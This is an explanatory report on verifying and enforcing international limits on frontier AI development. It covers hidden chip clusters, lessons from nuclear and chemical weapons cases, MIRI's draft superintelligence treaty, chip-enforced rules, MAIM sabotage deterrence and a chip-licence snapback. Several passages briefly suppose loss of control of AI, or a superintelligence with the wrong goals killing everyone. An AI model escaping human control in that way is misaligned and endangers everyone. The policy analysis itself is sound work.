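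Most AI verification methods are still being researched. Baker and colleagues thought interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of development. About two years later, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot of network monitoring and repeated computation that ran on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo is a company that builds these tools, so it has no reason to understate its progress. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues from the US, China and elsewhere, still said the methods "vary in maturity".

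Inspectors could always have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as reliable. Switching them off would also stop every permitted use, and governments would be less likely to sign an agreement that required it.

Neither of the two main studies analyses punishment. Scher and Thiergart state that "enforcement is out of scope", and Baker and colleagues only list some possible penalties.

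### The search for hidden clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden clusters are the hardest part of the problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually recognise its cooling equipment. A cluster of 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is trying to hide them. They also estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips may have no identifiable owner.

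This matters more when the ceiling is lower, because a smaller cluster could pass it. Stricter agreements would therefore be harder to verify. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At a third of that speed, 1,000 H100s would pass a ceiling of 10^24 operations in about five weeks. Reaching 10^27 would take 10,000 H100s nearly ten years, or 100,000 about a year.

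New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But Iraq, North Korea and Syria all gave inspectors false initial declarations, and Syria's went uncorrected for more than a decade. Better technology for monitoring known data centres would not find chips that a country had left out of its declaration.

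### Sorting the failures in the weapons cases

The table groups the failures by their main cause. Some cases had more than one, so the grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

| Cause | Examples | Would stronger proof have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late discovery | Iraq's programme before 1991; Iran's Natanz plant; Syria's reactor | Mostly, if inspectors could also have found undeclared sites |
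| Disputed facts | The range of Russia's 9M729 missile; Syria's bombed reactor; Iraq's missing weapons in 2003 | Partly, because some governments did not want to be convinced |
| Blocked verdicts | Russia's closure of the joint investigation in Syria; no OPCW mandate to name the users of tear gas in Ukraine | Seldom |
| Blocked responses | North Korea in 1993 and 2003; the vetoed sanctions on Syria; Iran after the 2026 referral | Seldom |
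| Abandoned responses | The American withdrawal from the Iran deal; the erosion of sanctions on Iraq; the end of the UN panel on North Korea | No |

Better verification would help most with the late discovery of violations. Inspectors did not find Natanz or the Syrian reactor themselves, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the IAEA's detection of Iraq's secret programme depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A complete record of chips leaving factories would give an AI inspectorate a better starting point than the IAEA had with uranium.

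Stronger proof would also settle some disputes over facts. If Russia and the United States had shared reliable flight data, they could not have argued for six years about how far the 9M729 had flown. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly dispute whether a government had ordered a violation or a company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that a government that stayed silent would come under suspicion.

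In the other three groups, the obstacle was usually a decision by a powerful government. Russia closed the investigation in Syria after it had produced strong evidence, and the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within its limits. More accurate reports would probably not have changed either decision.

An agreement could, however, make it harder for one country to shut down the monitoring. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would each run their own verification, and neither could end the other's by a vote. But the findings would come from a rival government, so other countries might trust them less than those of a neutral agency.

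### Can proof change a protector's mind?

There is some evidence that clearer proof of a violation can weaken political resistance to acting on it. China voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after a nuclear explosion that nobody could dispute. The IAEA Board reached its verdict on Libya, which had confessed, much faster than either of its verdicts on Iran, which denied the accusations. When the facts are beyond dispute, a government protecting the violator has to defend the violation itself, which is more embarrassing than asking for further investigation.

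The same countries also provide evidence for the other side. The Security Council imposed no penalty on North Korea in 1993, after laboratory analysis had proved its declaration false, and did even less in 2003, after North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors. The verdict on Libya came quickly partly because Libya was already giving up its weapons, so no one had to take on the burden of enforcing it.

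China's change of vote in 2006 is also weak evidence that better monitoring would help. It came after North Korea tested a finished weapon, which could be detected without inspectors. Under an AI agreement, governments would have to act on evidence of preparation, such as a training run whose electricity use did not match its declaration, and the weapons cases include few examples of a reluctant power doing that.

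### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates Iklé's point that detection deters only if consequences follow. A government expects to gain 30 from cheating and keeps the gain even if caught, as North Korea kept its plutonium. The expected penalty is the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment once detected, times the full penalty of 100.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Expected cost | Is cheating worth a gain of 30? |
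|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 19.8 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | No |

Even certain detection would not deter this government if it has only a one-in-five chance of being punished when caught, because the expected penalty would be just 20. With these figures, verification can deter it only if that chance is above 0.3.

Verification still matters above that level. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the chance of punishment must exceed 0.5 to deter cheating. If detection is 0.99, a chance of punishment just above 0.3 is enough. Better verification therefore reduces the political will an agreement needs, but cannot replace it.

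The calculation treats the chances of detection and punishment as independent, but they probably are not. If clearer evidence also made governments more willing to act, and raised the chance of punishment from 0.2 to 0.35, near-perfect detection would bring the expected penalty to almost 35 and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Supporters of AI verification need only a modest effect of this kind. The weapons cases do not show that they can count on it, since the response to North Korea became weaker as the evidence became clearer. However, that is one country over ten years, and the Council was also divided over Iraq in 2003.

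Weak enforcement can also weaken verification, because governments that do not expect violations to be punished may not bother to look for them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, says that states historically have not requested challenge inspections of violators with a great-power patron. Violations by a protected country would then be less likely to be detected than the technology suggests. The paper proposes that unusual readings from an AI monitoring network should trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. Governments could then no longer avoid the issue by not requesting an inspection, but they would still have to decide what to do about the results.

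Governments that comply can also be punished, as Iran was in 2018. Suppose a compliant government faces a one-in-ten chance of the same penalty, or an expected penalty of 10. In the table's first row, cheating then adds only 2 to that expected penalty. Good verification could protect honest governments from false accusations, but only if their accusers accept the results. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq before the inspectors had finished.

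### Intentions and warning time

Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, supports creating an international AI inspectorate and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, he wrote that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and the war happened anyway. He somewhat overstates the agreement, since Iran disputed the evidence from its undeclared sites and China and Russia voted against the Board's finding. Still, nobody denied that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

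The unresolved question was whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, which is harder for inspectors to verify than how much uranium it has. Brundage expects the same difficulty with AI. He writes that governments might manage to track the ten largest data centres but would find it much harder to know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The problem may be worse for AI because the same chips can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next.

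Brundage also worries about breakout time, which the Iran deal tried to keep to about a year. He thinks some dangerous changes with AI could take hours, minutes or seconds, but he accepts that the most dangerous activities might take months. For comparison, snapback took thirty days, and the IAEA Board took fifteen months to refer Iran after its finding.

A ban on large training runs would probably leave more time than Brundage's shortest estimates, since such runs usually last for months. But inspectors would have to detect the violation during the run. If they found out after the developer had trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the result would be "information, not a warning". A government can destroy a centrifuge plant, but it may never know whether it has found every copy of a model. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without another training run by giving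 it more computing time when it answers, so a check on training alone would miss some advances.

Brundage suggests that AI systems might help audit other AI systems quickly. That could shorten the time needed to find violations, but would do little to speed up governments' decisions about how to respond.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that more powerful monitoring could leave less room for an agreement. One of his examples is the failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have provided more assurance, but also more chances to spy.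 The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Records that show whether an AI training run was legal could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or which data centres work for its military. As analysis improves, a rival could learn more from the same records, including old ones it had stored. The inspected government therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

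Cryptographic methods should weaken this cycle, because they are meant to confirm that a developer obeyed a rule and disclose nothing else. Daley accepts that they can limit what a check reveals, but objects that intelligence agencies could combine even a yes-or-no answer with satellite pictures, electricity use and hiring records. He adds that researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure on only six narrow tasks, which does not show that these methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

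Daley's argument is a forecast from nuclear history, since no AI agreement exists to test it on, and that history includes a strong counterexample. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that for thirteen years under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both governments accepted the risk of spying because they wanted the treaty. Daley's cycle is most likely to prevent an agreement when at least one side is unsure it wants one, and he says that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring.

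He recommends that American and Chinese experts test verification methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. As a precedent, he cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests. Negotiators later built those methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty now has a worldwide monitoring system, but it has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

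## How proposed AI agreements would punish a proven violation

Few proposals for AI agreements explain what would happen after inspectors proved a violation. Three published exceptions are a draft treaty, chips that enforce rules by themselves, and a theory that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage. None copies snapback, the rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but governments could adapt it to the trade in AI chips.

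### The draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to kill everyone, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

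A government that suspected another of a violation would notify that government and the Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafters hope this is quick enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force, but they set no deadline for the ruling. Accusers would not have to prove intent, which was the unresolved question about Iran, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

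If the Council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military attack. However, the articles on voting and disputes do not require an accused member to abstain, so the United States or China could block a verdict on itself or shield another country. The consensus rule covers only "proactive" decisions, which the draft does not define, but an order to surrender hardware would almost certainly count as one.

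The Council could also fail to order an inspection. The MIRI drafters took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority blocks it, but they required the consent of every Council member. The accused country must also approve the inspectors. American and Chinese intelligence services would keep watching each other, so they might still detect a violation, but the countries would have no shared finding.

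The veto helps enforcement in one respect. A declared training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each country could stop the other's declared projects without a vote. The technical body could also order operators to switch off chips whose use it could not verify, but the chip owner's government could veto the order if it sat on the Council.

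This Council might act more easily than the Security Council against countries other than the United States and China, since two governments could block it instead of five. If both agreed, as the five permanent members did about Iraq in 1991, they could impose harsh terms. A case against the United States or China would look more like the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, which joint commissions failed to settle.

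Any party with "credible evidence" that a country is developing superintelligence, or is about to, could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres without the Council's prior permission. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these requirements.

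The Council would review each attack afterwards, again by consensus, so it could not condemn an American attack on China or a Chinese attack on the United States. An earlier web draft had the Council report its review to a conference of all the parties, but the November text omits this step.

The legal basis for attacks is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, as Israel did over Iran, and would face the same objection to preventive force. Members could promise not to object, but the draft also permits attacks on countries that never joined, and the UN Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it.

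The drafters cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They say these show that such measures are possible, but not that they work. This caution is justified because Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years before the 1998 bombing, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 attack. The draft lets the coalition end a protective action by certifying that the forbidden work has stopped, but certifying this would be difficult if the attack had driven the inspectors out. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres would be much harder to believe.

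Enforcement might matter less for AI. Scher (2025), one of the drafters, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner along with everyone else. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat. But a government that thought it could control the system would still expect to gain, and the drafters keep force in reserve for such governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

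A violator might try to leave the agreement, as North Korea left the NPT. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country would have to give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the NPT, and the other members could use that time to make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. That might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it would again depend on that country's cooperation.

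### Rules enforced by the chips

A different approach would rely on AI chips with a secure processor that can check and restrict what the chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes these chips and compares two kinds of agreement that could use them.

In the first kind of agreement, the chips only supply proof of compliance. Governments agree on limits, and if one breaks them or stops supplying proof, the others retaliate, probably by dropping the limits too. The main penalty is the return of an unrestricted race. The INF Treaty ended in much the same way, although Russia kept its banned missile.

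Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when that penalty would be enough to deter cheating. They give a working agreement a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control of AI, and p is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. Cheating is worthwhile when W(1 − d)p is greater than 1. If d is 0.1, p has to exceed about 0.74 when W is 1.5, and about 0.56 when W is 2.

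Quick detection keeps p close to one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once. On these figures, verification alone might sustain an agreement, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. The authors accept that most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If a government valued defeat at 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

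In the second kind of agreement, the chips block forbidden work. For example, they might block the training of any model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. Governments would make the difficult decision when they adopted the rule, before any violation. If the chips worked as intended, nobody would have to prove a breach, vote on a penalty or persuade customs officers to apply it. The vetoes over Syria and the silence over North Korea in 2003 came after the violation, when a protector could weigh a particular ally's interests.

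A chip would accept new rules only if they carried cryptographic signatures, made with secret keys, from a fixed set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. If every approver had to sign, each would have a veto, but the veto would protect the existing rules instead of the violator, because no country could repeal a limit alone. Each approver could also block a stricter limit, so new restrictions would need the agreement of the approver least worried about the risk.

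Aarne and Petrie would make each update expire, perhaps after three months, and lock any chip that had not received a new one. This would keep everyone on the latest rules, but an approver could refuse to sign the next update and threaten to shut down all the chips. The threat would be most dangerous if it came from a government that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips.

To prevent this, some of the approvers could be allowed to extend the old rules. If one signature were enough, a government might secretly extend outdated rules for its own data centres. If three approvers decided by majority, two could act together against the third. The paper also considers a fallback that would always allow small computations, but describes it as very hard to build into early versions.

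Controls built into chips cannot detect every danger, because whether a computation is harmful often depends on what people do with the results. Countries would still have older chips without the controls. A country that could make its own chips could also leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, though the other countries would have time to notice.

The authors worry most about a hidden flaw that frees one country while its rivals remain bound, so they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable unless a violation lasting only hours could be decisive. They did not find that exception particularly plausible in 2025.

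### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a government would use means it already has to sabotage a rival's project before the project could produce a superintelligence that only the rival controlled. The paper, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It presents MAIM as a description of existing incentives, not a call to attack anybody.

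Under MAIM, no institution would declare a breach. Each government would judge from its own intelligence whether one had occurred, then respond with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, which suggests that one act of sabotage may not be enough. China could also do far more damage to the United States in retaliation than Iran could.

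Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of destruction gives a country determined to race little reason to stop. Iklé saw the same weakness in responses that only cancel a cheater's gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a racing country by making it spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and might push it towards less dangerous methods. They also doubt that any state would continue despite the threat. The argument about delay is convincing, but it does not show that the threat would deter a country from racing.

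Good intelligence would be essential. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are only rough signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A government might also mistake a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Fear of being attacked first would add to the pressure to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and better communication would reduce them.

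*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, notes that security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for a rival government to watch the work and sabotage it.

Governments would also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anybody to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that governments could set earlier limits. They also defend some vagueness, noting that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly which ones. But crossing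 the line in AI research could be harder to identify than a power-grid failure, because a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually, with no clear moment at which it crossed the line.

Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are probably only months apart, while Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could widen a small gap very quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if leaders believe in it beforehand, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. But it notes that even temporary deterrence could give researchers more time to solve technical safety problems.

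Other RAND researchers prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, the rival would gain less from cheating, and a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

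### A snapback for AI chips

A snapback for AI would apply a penalty unless the participants agreed to stop it. The expiring chip updates work roughly this way, but governments could also do it with ordinary export licences. Countries could trade AI chips and the machines that make them under six-month licences. After a complaint, the licences would lapse in thirty days unless every participant voted to continue them. The accused could not veto the penalty, because its vote alone could not extend the licences.

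Daley recommends penalties that could fit this arrangement, such as stricter inspections and suspending reciprocal market access, and says the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

The chip industry suits this penalty better than the arms trade did. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher estimates that about three factories produce all the main processor components. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could apply the penalty by stopping exports, whereas the arms embargo on Iran depended above all on Russia and China.

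The table compares the weaknesses that appeared in Iran's case with possible remedies.

| Weakness in 2025 | Possible remedy for AI | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had authority to decide whether a notice was valid | An arbitrator who must rule within thirty days | The United States or China could ignore the ruling |
| Washington had already restored its own sanctions | Ease existing export controls first, so that there is something to withdraw | Chips delivered before the breach would keep working |
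| All the UN sanctions returned at once | Cut supplies in stages | A careful cheater might accept the first stage |
| The right to use snapback was about to expire | No expiry date | The parties would face the threat indefinitely |
| The panel of experts needed regular renewal | A mandate that lasts until every party votes to end it | A government could still refuse to let monitors in |

The second weakness would be the hardest to overcome. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so it has already used much of the penalty it would want to threaten, as it had with Iran by 2025. For snapback to be an effective threat, Washington would first have to sell China more powerful chips, which China would still have if the agreement failed.

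Stopping new supplies would also take effect slowly, because AI chips remain useful for several years. At full speed, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. At a third of that speed, they would take about five weeks. A forbidden run could therefore be finished or nearly finished before a thirty-day notice period ended. Licences built into the chips would work faster, since existing chips would lock when the licences lapsed, but each government would have to trust that its rival could not lock its chips during a crisis.

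This version of snapback would also be unequal. China's most obvious counterpart to chip controls is its dominance in refining rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and chipmaking equipment need. The country with the stronger hold on supplies could let licences lapse on a weak accusation, or leave the agreement with little harm to itself, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Ending both sides' privileges together would discourage false complaints, but it would also discourage complaints about real violations.

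### The proposals of November 2026

The political proposals made in November 2026 do not go this far. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so there is little a signatory could clearly breach. Neither the United States nor China signed.

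On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is a condition for going ahead, like the draft treaty's approval of training runs, but it does not settle who would stop a laboratory that ignored it.

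On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent overseers could establish that a country had broken the rules, but governments would still have to negotiate the response. If they left it to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto it.

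### When the enforcers are also the parties

In most of the weapons cases, powerful states dealt with a weaker violator. The same could be true for most countries under an AI agreement, and because chipmaking is so concentrated, the enforcers would have more leverage than enforcers had over North Korea or Iraq. But that leverage may not last. MIRI's drafters warn that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw, so they want tighter controls on chipmaking machines than on chips.

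The closest precedents for a violation by the United States or China are the American–Soviet treaties. In disputes over those treaties, much depended on what Washington could offer Moscow in return. The most credible penalty for either country breaking an AI agreement would probably be losing something it valued, such as trade or the other side's restraint. The other country could impose this penalty without a joint verdict, but it would lose its force if relations were already bad.

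Governments would have less time to respond than in most of the weapons cases. Six years passed between the discovery of the radar and Moscow's promise to remove it, but the unfinished radar posed little immediate danger. A completed training run would be much harder to undo, because hidden copies of the model could survive. This strengthens the case for rules that apply before a run begins, whether inspectors or chips enforce them.

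For violations that get past those rules, the agreement could require an accused member of the Executive Council to abstain. But the Council would have only two members, so the accuser would judge the case alone. The Council would need enough other members to reach a verdict without either power, and it would have to decide by majority vote, because under consensus each new member would have a veto. The OPCW has a system like this, which its members used to suspend Syria's voting rights despite Russian opposition. To adopt one, Washington and Beijing would have to give up their control of the Council, which MIRI's drafters gave them because they thought no agreement could work without both countries.
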